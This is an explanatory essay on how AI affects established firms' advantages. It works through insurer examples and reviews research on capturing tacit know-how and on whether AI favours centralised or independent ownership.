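Before AI, half of the established insurer's £20 lead came from know-how and half from cheaper routine work. After AI, the lead is £10, and all of it comes from know-how. The insurer's managers could truthfully say that their advantage now rests entirely on their people's experience, even though they earn half as much on each policy. The lead from know-how is still £10, and it looks more important only because the other £10 has gone.

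The insurer's own costs fell by £45 a policy, but its price fell by £55. Customers got the whole saving and £10 more.

With the profit on each policy halved, the insurer must sell twice as many policies to earn the same total profit. If customers keep their total spending constant, sales rise by a factor of 2.2 and total profit rises from £20 to about £22. That assumption is optimistic for motor insurance, because most drivers are already legally required to have it and few people would buy a second car just because insurance was cheaper. If sales did not rise at all, total profit would fall to £10. Demand for legal advice or custom software may respond much more to price, so a firm with scarce know-how in those fields has a better chance of gaining.

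The third row is worse for the established insurer. Suppose AI also helps the start-up's inexperienced handlers decide when to settle, so that work needing know-how costs the start-up £32 instead of £40. The established insurer has lost none of its knowledge and its handlers are still better, but its profit is £2 a policy, or about £5 in total even with the increase in sales. It would have to sell ten times as many policies as before AI to earn the original £20. A fairly modest 20% improvement in the start-up's judgement does more damage to total profit than the 90% fall in the established insurer's cost of routine work.

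In this example, know-how still complements AI, within limits. Before AI, losing the know-how lead would have raised the insurer's cost by £10 and cut its total profit from £20 to £10. Once AI does the routine work, losing the lead would eliminate the insurer's entire £22 profit. The insurer therefore has more than twice as much reason to protect its know-how, although its profit has risen by only £2. The lead becomes more valuable only because sales rise. If sales stayed the same, it would be worth £10 both before and after.

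An established firm can lose much of its advantage to AI if its lead comes from routine work. Suppose another old insurer owes its success to efficient paperwork. It spends £40 a policy on routine work and £36 on work needing know-how, and it faces the same start-up. Before AI, it makes £24 a policy, more than the first insurer. When routine work costs everyone £5, it makes £4 a policy, and its total profit falls to about £9. From outside, the two insurers might look equally experienced and well run.

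The example depends on several assumptions, some of which favour the established insurer. It assumes that only one firm has the superior know-how. If a second established insurer could also run a policy for £37, the price would fall to £37 whatever the start-up did, which is why rarity is one of the conditions in Barney's 1991 test. The example also assumes that the established insurer can adopt AI as fully as a firm with no old systems or surplus offices. If its routine work still cost £15, its total cost would equal the start-up's £45 and it would make no profit.

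Other changes help the established insurer. Nielsen and colleagues expect shareholders in financial services to keep most of the gain from AI, at least for now, because a few large firms dominate and regulation keeps others out. If regulation kept the start-up out of motor insurance and the price stayed at £100, the established insurer would make £65 a policy. That profit would come from its protected position, and an insurer with no special know-how could earn most of it. AI might also improve good judgement more than poor judgement. Suppose AI lets each experienced handler supervise many more claims, which cuts the established insurer's handling cost from £30 to £20 a policy, while the start-up's falls only from £40 to £38. The established insurer then makes £18 a policy, and its total profit is about £42, twice what it was before AI.

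### What might stay scarce

This last possibility is the exception that Barney and Reeves (2024) allow, in *AI Won't Give You a New Sustainable Advantage*, to their rule that AI removes advantages more often than it creates them. They reason from history in the article's opening, which the BCG Henderson Institute has published. They write that steam engines, electric motors and personal computers created enormous value but rarely gave the firms that used them a lasting advantage, because nearly every firm had to adopt them. These technologies also often removed incumbents' advantages and let new competitors in.

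Klarna, a financial services company, reported in February 2024 that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, at much lower cost and with no loss of customer satisfaction. Barney and Reeves cite this as an example and point out that any other company could make similar savings: "Value is created but not captured—at least not for long." The second row of the table shows the same result for routine work. Their exception for advantages that rivals cannot replicate with AI is harder to apply, because a firm cannot know in advance which of its advantages those are. Judgement about settlements is one such advantage in the second row, but by the third row rivals can mostly replicate it with AI.

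In a 2025 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, Wingate, Burns and Barney expect creativity to distinguish firms. Such creativity includes research, new uses of AI, unusual partnerships and new ways of reaching customers. Barney illustrated the reasoning to the University of Utah with an example in which everyone who asks AI for seven toothbrush innovations gets much the same seven, because the model aggregates what is already known.

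The toothbrush example assumes that everyone gives the model the same information, which weakens it. A manufacturer that gave the model ten years of complaints from dentists would probably get a different list from a rival that had none. The example therefore supports private records as a source of advantage about as well as it supports creativity. Creativity favours no particular size or age of firm. The start-up's thirty employees may have better ideas about insurance than the established insurer's staff, who have spent decades doing it one way. If creativity is what stays scarce, large incumbents may not stay ahead.

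Schonthal (2026), in *The Innovation Advantage GenAI Can’t Give You*, attributes the remaining advantage to insight into where a firm should direct its business. An experienced insurer might have this insight from years of watching which customers leave and why. But Schonthal adds that generative AI can help a firm find it by revealing data and patterns. On that view, AI can also help rivals find some of this scarce insight.

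BCG is the least optimistic about know-how. Nielsen and colleagues rank advantages and place knowledge and expertise in the deep but fragile group, along with operational excellence and "stock data", the data a firm has already collected. They expect "flow data", which a product keeps generating as people use it, to last. The established insurer's forty years of claims files would count as stock data, and this week's claims as flow data. If BCG is right, both the files and the handlers' experience are in the category that AI threatens most.

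The report also describes "hollowing", in which revenue, market share and customer retention all look healthy while profit falls. In the third row of the table, for example, the established insurer keeps all its customers and they spend as much as before AI, but its profit is down by about three-quarters.

BCG expects the most dangerous entrants to take only the most profitable part of a business. Its examples are Sierra and Decagon, whose AI agents answer customers' queries for a fee per successful resolution, leaving the established firm with the hard cases. Suppose an insurer handles claims for other companies at a flat £50 each. Nine claims in ten cost it £5 and the tenth, a dispute, costs £200, so it makes an average of £25.50 a claim. If an entrant takes the easy claims at £10, the insurer loses £150 on every claim it has left. BCG treats such leftovers as poor business, which they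 are at a flat £50, but the insurer could start charging £250 for a dispute, provided that no rival can handle one for less. Its know-how in handling disputes would then earn a visible profit for the first time, because profits on the easy claims had previously covered the losses on disputes.

BCG sells advice on how to respond to AI, and its report urges executives to audit their advantages and redesign their organisations. BCG therefore has a commercial interest in warning about a threat that does not show in clients' headline figures. The ranking rests on examples, such as the 257 billion transactions a year that Visa's fraud models learn from, and examples cannot show how fast expertise is losing its value across an industry. The sources are also not independent of one another, since Barney co-wrote two of the articles and Reeves chairs BCG's research institute.

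Their disagreement about know-how concerns the £8 difference between the second and third rows of the table. Barney and Reeves's exception covers know-how if AI leaves the start-up's judgement roughly unchanged. BCG's ranking assumes that AI can supply much of what the start-up's handlers have not had time to learn.

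## How AI captures unwritten know-how, and what it misses

How much of the established insurer's judgement AI can supply to the start-up depends partly on why nobody wrote that judgement down. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray (2000) argued that people often leave knowledge unwritten because they don't expect the benefit to justify the time needed to record it and keep the record current. On this view, much of what looks tacit is knowledge that nobody has yet had a good enough reason to record. A group may also have absorbed a written guide so thoroughly that nobody opens it any more, and an outsider then mistakes the group's knowledge for instinct.

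AI lowers the cost of writing knowledge down. Suppose the established insurer has audio of 3,000 hour-long discussions of difficult claims. One person would need most of two working years to listen to them all and note the reasons for each decision. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a model could read a 12,000-token transcript and write a 1,000-token summary for about 14 cents per discussion, or roughly $400 for the whole set, plus transcription. If Cowan, David and Foray are right, firms will now write down a lot of knowledge that they used to leave in people's heads.

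### Learning from examples instead of rules

Cowan, David and Foray largely set aside knowledge that nobody could put into words at any price. The labour economist David Autor (2014) examined such knowledge in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. Programmers have to state every step of a traditional computer program. But people can't state the steps they follow when they break an egg over the edge of a bowl or write a persuasive paragraph, so nobody could program a computer to do these things. Autor called this Polanyi's paradox, and it helps explain why computers took over bookkeeping decades before they could write a decent letter.

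Learning from examples avoids the paradox because nobody has to state the rule. A programmer gives the system several thousand old claims files and an experienced handler's decision on each. The system predicts each decision, compares its prediction with the real one, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to bring the next prediction closer. After enough rounds, it can predict decisions on claims it has never processed. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) say in *Generative AI at Work* that such systems infer instructions from examples.

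*The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2026) calls the result "tacit machine knowledge", because people find it as hard to extract a set of rules from the model as from the handler. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this. Faraj, Perez Torrents and colleagues (2025), in *A time for monsters*, point out that a language model asked how it reached an analogy will produce a plausible causal argument, which masks the statistical operations that produced the answer. The insurer could therefore give every handler something like its best handler's judgement and still have no new rules to add to the manual.

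A firm can also copy a trained model at little cost, whereas a handler passes on her judgement slowly, by working beside people. So it matters who owns the captured knowledge.

### Training on the records of skilled workers

The best evidence that this kind of capture works comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a large American company that sells business software. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered questions from small-business owners by text chat. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time finding out what was wrong.

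The company bought an AI tool that a supplier had built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The supplier trained the tool on past chats, each labelled with results such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. During new chats, the tool suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

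Most agents who got the tool received it between autumn 2020 and early 2021, at different times even within the same team, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had it with similar agents who were still waiting. Their data cover 3 million chats and 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 got the tool. Access raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average, from about two. Managers chose who got the tool first, which could have biased the result, but a small randomised pilot showed similar effects.

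The gains went mainly to less skilled and newer agents. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Agents in their first month gained about 0.7 problems an hour, and agents with more than a year's experience gained nothing. Among the best agents, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction fell slightly. This is roughly what one would expect if the tool was passing on habits that the best agents already had.

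New agents without the tool took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 solved problems an hour, while those who had it from the start took two. Dierickx and Cool argued that a firm can't speed up the accumulation of know-how without paying heavily, and here software cut the wait by at least six months. But the study covers only know-how that people pick up within a year, so it can't show whether the same method would work for lessons that take a decade.

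Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked for skilled agents' habits in other agents' writing. They scored how similar two sets of chats were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Chats by low-skilled and high-skilled agents without the tool scored 0.55, and this did not change over time. Among agents with the tool, the score rose to 0.61. That is about halfway from 0.55 to a ceiling of 0.67, the score when a skilled agent's own chats from before and after she got the tool were compared. Low-skilled agents changed their writing more than top agents did, so they probably account for most of the rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since the mix of customers' problems also affects what agents write.

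When software failures took the tool offline, agents who had used it for about three months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Agents who had usually ignored its suggestions showed no such improvement. The failures were rare and the estimates are noisy, but they suggest that other agents had learned some of the top agents' skills through the model.

Training on records works less well where there are few records. In the customer-support data, two topics made up half of all chats and sixteen topics made up more than 90%. The tool cut the length of chats by about 10% on the most common topics, 14% on moderately rare ones and 11% on the rarest, and it offered no suggestion when it had too few examples. The gain was largest on the moderately rare problems, which any one agent had seldom met but the company as a whole had seen often. The model had pooled the experience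 of thousands of people who mostly never spoke to each other, which a single expert could not have done. But a type of dispute that the established insurer has seen twice in ten years leaves only two examples in the records, however much the senior handler learnt from them.

The study also provides little evidence about know-how that exists between people. The support agents worked alone, without having to pass a case from handler to engineer to lawyer, and one agent's work did not directly affect another's. The product was also fairly stable, so old chats remained a good guide to new problems. However, GPT-3 was far weaker than the models of 2026, so the study may understate what training on records can now achieve.

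The start-up insurer would like the outcome in the last row of the earlier table, where its inexperienced handlers become nearly as good as the established insurer's. The customer-support study makes that outcome believable, but the novices in that study learnt from records of experienced agents doing the same job for the same company. The start-up has two years of claims and few experts, so someone else would have to supply the examples.

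### Searching a firm's documents and messages

A firm can also give a model documents to read without changing the model itself. In retrieval, software cuts the firm's manuals, customer records and emails into short passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write an answer. Emails may be more useful than manuals, because a handler who would never name a dishonest repair shop in an official document may well have warned a colleague about it in a message.

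Search is the weak point. Bakal (2026) argues in *Knowledge Activation* that retrieval selects fragments of text that resemble the question, while an employee needs the ones that bear on what to do next. A question about a repair shop might bring up ten old warnings and miss the one notice that the shop has new owners. Retrieval would then spread the established insurer's outdated distrust of the shop faster than gossip did.

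*GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI assistant customised with a firm's own knowledge. The trial involved 316 employees from 42 teams at a European technology services firm. After three months, employees with the assistant had become significantly more central in the firm's networks than those who worked as usual without it, meaning that they worked with more colleagues and exchanged knowledge with them more often.

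The trial also compared specialists, who have deep expertise in one area, with generalists, who combine work from several. An earlier version, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, identifies the specialists as technical support staff and the generalists as sales staff. Specialists gained more as knowledge-sharing partners, while generalists gained more in the number of projects they carried out. HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI* reports that employees with the assistant added an average of 7.8 working contacts, versus 1.1 for the others, and 5.2 knowledge-sharing contacts, versus 0.8.

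The specialists became more central, which suggests that the assistant had not captured most of what they knew. If it had, their colleagues should have had less reason to consult them. Büchsenschuss and colleagues had predicted this result because they expected the assistant to free up time for collaboration and make each person a more valuable source of knowledge. A salesman who has already read the relevant documents may also ask better questions, which only the specialist can answer. On either account, the firm's documents made its unwritten know-how more useful and did not replace it, at least over three months.

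The trial's comparison group had no AI assistant, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the company's own knowledge and how much from access to an AI model. The trial also measured projects and contacts, which may not lead to profit. Its precision is uncertain too, because the earlier version of the paper describes randomly assigning whole teams, while the later version describes randomly assigning their members. If the firm assigned whole teams, the result rests on 42 randomly assigned units rather than 316.

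### Instruction files for AI agents

A firm can give an AI agent written instructions for its work. Someone who knows the job writes a file setting out when a procedure applies, which steps to take, which tools to use and when to stop and ask a person. The agent reads this file before it starts. The established insurer's file on injury claims might include instructions to look up the claimant's earlier claims before making any offer, and to pass the case to the fraud team if the same solicitor keeps appearing.

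These files mostly capture knowledge that people could have written down earlier but did not, which is the kind that interested Cowan, David and Foray. A new colleague can ask the person at the next desk, so nobody needed to write everything down. An agent that works through 500 claims overnight will make the same mistake 500 times if the file leaves something out, so writing it down is much more useful.

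Polanyi's paradox fully applies again, however, because a person has to state the rule. A handler can write "check who owns the repair shop". She could also write "settle early if the claimant seems tired of the dispute", but that helps only a reader who can already tell when a claimant is tired of it. A capable model may have learned some of the general signs from its training data, but it won't have learned how people in this insurer's region tend to show them.

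Evidence from software development is mixed. Bakal cites two studies of instruction files for AI agents. In a test, Liu and colleagues found that the files cut agents' running time by 28% and their token use by 16%. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the files lowered the share of tasks agents completed and raised costs by more than 20%, whether people or models had written them. One reason could be that a model can take in only so much text at once, and its performance gets worse as irrelevant text builds up. A firm that wrote down everything its handlers know might therefore get worse decisions than one that used its know-how to choose instructions carefully.

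Bakal thinks the answer is to give the files a fixed structure, with automatic checks that the agent has met the firm's standards. He reports that Yahoo now uses 87 such files, and that 67 engineers who answered an anonymous survey said the files saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week, or about 6.5% of a 40-hour week. But people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and Bakal works for Yahoo and is promoting his own method. Measurements of the engineers' finished work would be more convincing.

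### What never enters the record

Ioannis Antonoglou is co-founder and chief technology officer of Reflection AI, which builds AI models that anyone can download. In October 2026 he told the news outlet Semafor that companies will have to throw out what they have done for decades and find new ways to measure and carry out their work (Albergotti, 2026, *The AI era will redefine business*). In *Data captures the output, not the work*, Neely (2026) quotes him as saying that much of the context missing from existing records is "we jump on a call, or someone shared something or said something". Neely adds that companies keep transactions and finished documents but almost never record why a senior person rang one client before another.

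Antonoglou guessed that it would take "maybe a decade or two decades" for companies to really rethink how they work. As a seller of models, he has an interest in persuading firms to rebuild themselves around AI, but no obvious interest in telling them it will take that long. His estimate is therefore perhaps more credible than a faster one would be, though it is still one person's guess.

Firms could record more of their calls, and AI has made the recordings cheap to use, but a recording contains only what people say aloud. A claims handler who decides within ten seconds to settle may say nothing about why, and two people who have worked together for fifteen years can settle a case with "it's another one of those", without explaining what they mean. Some employees will also keep their frankest remarks out of conversations they know are being recorded.

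Other knowledge is missing because it is too obvious for anyone to mention. Chatterji and colleagues describe NotCo, a Chilean-founded company that uses an AI system called Giuseppe to imitate animal products with plants. Giuseppe had access to chemical analyses, scientific papers and earlier recipes. Its recipe for one early attempt at milk included dill, and the milk came out green. Giuseppe had not learned from NotCo's data that people expect milk not to be green.

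NotCo responded by having its chefs and food scientists make and taste Giuseppe's recipes, then feeding their judgements back into the system. By 2021 more than twenty of them were testing over a hundred recipes a month. This is a useful way to capture know-how because a chef only has to say which version is better, not explain why. It led NotCo to a milk substitute made with pineapple and cabbage, which reached Whole Foods shops across the United States in 2020. A single success can't show how often the method succeeds. Chatterji is chief economist of OpenAI, though OpenAI did not support the work.

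The method also suited NotCo because mistakes were easy to see. Anyone in the kitchen could tell that the milk was green. If an AI system advised the start-up to contest the wrong injury claims, the start-up might not notice until the first cases reached court four years later. An experienced handler could correct the advice straight away, but the start-up turned to AI because it has too few of them.

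Perfume-making is a harder case, since much of the expertise depends on the perfumer's sense of smell. *Organizing across cognitive asymmetry in human–AI collaboration*, a qualitative study of professional perfumers in *Strategic Management Journal*, found a gap between what perfumers know through their senses and the codified knowledge that AI works with. Perfumers bridged it by dividing tasks with the AI according to what each did better, translating knowledge back and forth between tacit and codified forms, and steering the AI's proposals as their idea of the scent changed.

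A study of this kind can describe how people work, but it can't measure how much know-how the AI failed to capture. Claims handling is probably not much like perfume-making, because most of what a handler relies on reaches her as words, figures and photographs, which a model can also process. More generally, translating between an expert and a model is a skill that people learn through practice. A firm that is good at it may get more out of the same rented model than its rivals do, and that skill would be a new form of know-how.

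### Learning from results alone

For profits, it does not matter whether a model has the handler's knowledge or reaches equally good decisions another way. Faraj and colleagues suggest that AI may open routes to expertise that bypass the know-how built up through hands-on work. Neely regards a version of this as the strongest counter-argument to Antonoglou. A sufficiently capable machine might learn a job from its outcomes, and then it would not matter that nobody had recorded the calls. He thinks the evidence is thin on both sides and has not made up his mind.

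Antonoglou himself helped to build one of the best examples, AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that mastered several board games purely by playing against itself. SXSW London's speaker profile, *Ioannis Antonoglou*, lists him as a core architect of the system. AlphaZero started with the rules, tried moves, and made the ones that led to wins more likely. It didn't need a grandmaster to explain what a good position looks like or supply examples of good play. AI's success at rebuilding the source code of video games also depends on checkable results.

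In both cases the system can make as many attempts as it needs and check quickly and cheaply whether each one worked. The start-up can't do this with disputed insurance claims, because it can't contest the same claim a thousand times in different ways, and nobody has a simulator that reproduces how claimants, solicitors and judges behave. Published court judgments would help, but they are open to every insurer, and they are an unusual selection of disputes because most end in a settlement.

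The insurer's own results are also a selected sample, because its handlers used unwritten judgement to choose which claims to contest. Suppose contesting a claim costs £4,000 in legal fees and saves £6,000 if the insurer wins, so contesting pays only when the chance of winning is above two in three. Of every 100 disputes, experienced handlers contest 60 and win 48 of them. They settle the other 40 because something seems wrong, and they would have won only 10 of those. If the files don't record what put the handlers off, a model will calculate that the insurer wins 80% of contested cases and recommend contesting all 100.

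| Policy | Cases contested | Cases won | Net gain per 100 disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers choose which cases to contest | 60 | 48 | £48,000 |
| Model recommends contesting every case | 100 | 58 | −£52,000 |

The model in this example learns from perfectly accurate results, yet it still turns a profit into a loss. The insurer could correct it by contesting a random few of the claims its handlers would rather settle. Contesting one in ten of those claims would lose it about £10,000 per 100 disputes on average, which might be worth it for what it learnt. The customer-support tool didn't need such an experiment, because the company had records of both good and bad agents attempting the same problems.

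The number of cases also limits how much anyone can learn. Suppose one way of handling disputes wins 50% of the time and another wins 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, an insurer would need about 9,800 disputes handled in each way. If the insurer had 200,000 claims a year and one in a hundred became a serious dispute, collecting that many would take nearly ten years. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take only about 385 disputes handled in each way, which the insurer could collect in about five months, though it would still have to wait for the courts.

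A model that already knows a great deal of law and medicine may need far fewer cases to become good at the job than one that doesn't, but its owner would still need about as many to find out whether it is good. The reply to Antonoglou is therefore most convincing for work that produces quick and frequent results, such as answering support questions or pricing policies. It is weakest for rare disputes that take years to resolve, because a firm without experienced handlers would have to act on a model's advice long before it could know whether the advice was good.

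## Whether transferable knowledge favours larger or smaller firms

Suppose the established insurer has ten regional claims offices, and AI captures much of what each office's handlers know about local repair shops, solicitors and courts. Head office could then use that knowledge without asking the handlers, and might take over many of their decisions. But AI might also give an independent claims business in one region knowledge that only a large insurer's head office used to have. Economists disagree about which effect will be stronger, and so about whether AI will make firms larger or smaller.

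### Hayek's case for local control

Friedrich Hayek argued in a 1945 essay that no planning board could ever have the information needed to run a whole economy efficiently. He was replying to the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued in the 1930s that a board with enough information could do so. Much of that information is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is about to travel half empty, or where there is spare stock to use when deliveries fail. Nobody can collect all such facts and send them to the centre in time, and Hayek doubted that a single mind could cope with them if they did arrive. He concluded that the people on the spot should decide.

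In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens to this argument if AI removes both obstacles. They assume AI that can do all the cognitive work people can do, but no firm can rent such AI yet.

### Who should own the café

Their economic model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. First the three parties agree on who will own the premises and ovens. Then each makes an effort that no contract can cover. For example, a manager might learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and nobody can specify in advance exactly what she should find out. Finally they bargain over the proceeds, and each party's share depends partly on how well it could do without the others.

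Because of that bargaining, ownership affects a manager's incentive to learn. A manager who owns her café can leave the chain and still profit from what she has learnt about the neighbourhood. If headquarters owns the café, she has nowhere to use that knowledge when she leaves, so she has less reason to acquire it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a formula that pays each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined. The two managers can work together only through headquarters. A manager's reward for a little more effort then has three parts:

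- a third of what the effort adds when all three parties work together
- a sixth of what it adds when only she and headquarters do
- half of what it adds when she works alone.

Who should own the cafés depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés. If her knowledge of local tastes is worth 30% more to a chain that can plan its buying across both cafés, λ is 1.3. The second, α, is the share of her effort's value that she keeps if she runs her café without headquarters. It is close to zero for a café that depends on the chain's brand and close to one for a restaurant that people would visit under any name.

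Suppose first that local knowledge is transferable, so that whoever owns a café can also own the knowledge needed to run it. Let *v* be what a manager's effort adds when she and headquarters work with one café. If headquarters owns both cafés, the second part of her reward is λ*v*/6, and the third is zero because she has no café of her own. If she owns her café, those parts are *v*/6 and α*v*/2. The first part is the same in both cases. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

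$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. If α is 0.2, the condition requires λ to be above 1.6. If α is zero, any gain from coordination is enough. Central ownership can also produce more at a lower λ if headquarters' own effort matters a great deal.

In Hayek's case, the manager's knowledge cannot be transferred. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that a café is worth nothing without that knowledge. Owning a second café therefore gives headquarters no extra bargaining power unless that café's manager is there too, so λ drops out of the comparison. Headquarters has the same incentive whoever owns the cafés, but each manager has a stronger one if she owns hers. Local ownership is therefore always better in this case, however large the gain from coordination.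 When AI makes the knowledge transferable, the comparison depends on whether λ > 1 + 3α.

The switch is so sharp because a café is assumed to be worthless without its manager's knowledge. But an insurer's regional office that lost its list of dishonest repair shops would still settle claims, at a somewhat higher cost. In most real firms, AI would probably shift the balance gradually.

The model also can't show whether a distant head office would choose better menus than the manager, or settle the right claims, because ownership affects only how much effort each party makes. When all three parties work together, a given amount of effort produces the same output whoever owns the cafés.

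### How much headquarters can handle

Hayek's second obstacle was the limited capacity of one mind. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent it with *N* managers and a headquarters that can handle only *K* of their units. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better whenever

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \alpha\,\frac{N+1}{N-1}\right)$$

With ten units and an α of 0.2, the part in brackets is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. λ must then be above 2.49 if headquarters can handle five units, or above 1.24 if it can handle all ten. The table gives the threshold for other cases.

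| Units in the firm | Units headquarters can handle | Threshold for λ if α is 0.2 | Threshold for λ if α is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.49 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.56 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.24 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.04 | 18.16 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.20 | 1.82 |

A chain of a hundred units gains little from central ownership if its headquarters can keep track of only ten of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise this limit, *K*, because models can process hundreds of pages at once and retrieve other information as needed.

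However, the model exaggerates the effect of *K*, headquarters' capacity. It assumes that a manager whose unit belongs to headquarters but is beyond its capacity gets nothing from working with headquarters alone. A sensible head office would let such a unit run itself. If the manager got the ordinary value *v* instead, the threshold when headquarters can handle five of ten units would be 1.49, not 2.49. Doubling *K* would then lower the threshold by a sixth instead of by half.

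Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms on average, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They wrote in their September 2025 draft that powerful AI "shifts" the best place for control, but softened this to "can shift" in the abstract of the published chapter. They do not estimate λ or α for any industry, so their model shows what the outcome depends on but not how close any firm is to the threshold.

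### Cookies and Walmart

Their most vivid evidence comes from Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American retail chain. In the 1980s, the company used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and bake, which varieties to promote, whether to call in more staff and when to give out free samples. It based these instructions on live forecasts of customer numbers. The co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan."

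Walmart began linking its shops to its head office in Bentonville, Arkansas, by private satellite network in 1987, so that managers there could see sales of every product in every shop. By 1991 another system was automatically writing each shop's orders for new stock. Central managers rather than shop managers decided what each shop would sell and how much of it.

Both cases show headquarters taking over decisions once it could see and process enough local data, which supports the part of the argument about *K*. They are weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because Mrs. Fields and Walmart collected mainly sales figures, which a till can record without anyone having to explain how they work. At Mrs. Fields, the instructions on how to run a shop went from headquarters to the managers. Shop managers may also have known useful things that the system did not record, and neither case shows what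 the chain lost by no longer asking them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that the four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, but many other things changed in those decades.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit several limits to their argument. People still do better than AI at work that depends on touch or reading a face, and with rare cases that appear in few records. A local decision-maker can react faster when a signal takes too long to reach the centre, which may give local control an advantage in turbulent periods. Competition law can block mergers, privacy law can stop a firm from pooling its data, and many professions require a licensed person to decide. They expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves. For the established insurer, rare disputes are the most important exception.

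### When headquarters has the know-how

The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are wrong about who holds the tacit knowledge. In a franchise chain, much of it is held by headquarters staff who understand marketing and supply chains, and many of the local manager's decisions are already in the franchise manual. If AI makes tacit knowledge transferable, it could therefore give the local manager the knowledge that headquarters has. The owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand, plan stock and analyse her customers as well as a chain does, and might no longer need the chain.

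Goldfarb also points out that a small firm can benefit from coordination without giving up ownership. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, give millions of small sellers sophisticated tools for logistics, payments and analysis, while the sellers run their own businesses. This weakens the link between a high λ and a large firm. The sellers may not keep the gain, however, because a platform they can't do without can charge them for it.

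Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept part of this. They write that decentralisation can become feasible if headquarters' own knowledge becomes transferable to local managers. They still expect central ownership to have the advantage when λ is high and α is low.

But AI may also raise α, because a restaurant owner who can do her own forecasting keeps more of the value of her effort when she leaves the chain. Whether AI then favours central or independent ownership can depend on how many units headquarters could handle before. Suppose AI raises α from 0.2 to 0.8 in a chain of ten units and lets headquarters handle all ten. If headquarters could handle only five before, the threshold for λ falls from 2.49 to 1.98, which favours central ownership. If it could already handle eight, the threshold rises from 1.56 to 1.98, which favours the independent owner.

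Goldfarb's argument is most convincing for general business skills, which small firms used to lack because they couldn't afford a specialist, and less convincing for knowledge specific to one firm. A model that anyone can rent may have learnt a lot about marketing in general, but not how one chain negotiates with its flour supplier. Head office can also require its regional staff to record their calls, but an independent business can't require head office to do the same. Unless it leaks, knowledge therefore moves into head office more easily than out of it.

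Goldfarb's case depends on wide access to AI, which he expects openly released models and competition between suppliers to help provide. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation challenge. That result is encouraging for people thinking of starting a business, although the chains they compete with will also have AI.

The two sides disagree about what would count as evidence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted that one person will be able to run a company worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite this as a sign of centralisation, because one person would control so much. Goldfarb thinks it could equally be a sign of radical decentralisation, because an individual could compete with a large corporation. Such a firm would be large by sales but tiny by number of staff, so a prediction of "larger firms" is ambiguous without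 a measure of size.

### Who gains when experts supervise AI

A different line of research starts with experts' limited time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models firms in which workers handle ordinary problems and pass the hard ones to a more knowledgeable "solver". In a claims office, the solver would be the senior handler everyone asks about odd cases.

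Each person's knowledge, *z*, is the share of problems she can solve alone. Answering a question takes up a fraction *h* of the time a worker spends on one problem. A solver can therefore support

$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

workers with knowledge *z*. If *h* is 0.1 and the workers can solve 60% of problems, she can support 25 of them. If they can solve 80%, she can support 50, because each asks half as many questions.

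Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, all with the same knowledge, which any firm can rent. If AI knows about as much as an ordinary worker, the best experts switch to supervising AI, and some people who used to do routine work become solvers. If AI knows as much as a solver, people move from solving to routine work. With the less capable AI, experts whose previous workers knew less than the AI end up with larger teams, while those whose workers knew more end up with smaller ones.

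The experts' pay is more informative for the argument about advantage. Suppose AI agents can solve 80% of problems, and an expert who can solve 95% supports 50 of them. She raises each agent's success rate by 15 percentage points, which adds 7.5 solved problems in the time each agent spends on one problem. An expert who can solve 90% adds 5. A small difference in knowledge makes a 50% difference in the output an expert adds, because AI applies that knowledge to so many cases. In this way, cheap routine work might make good judgement more valuable.

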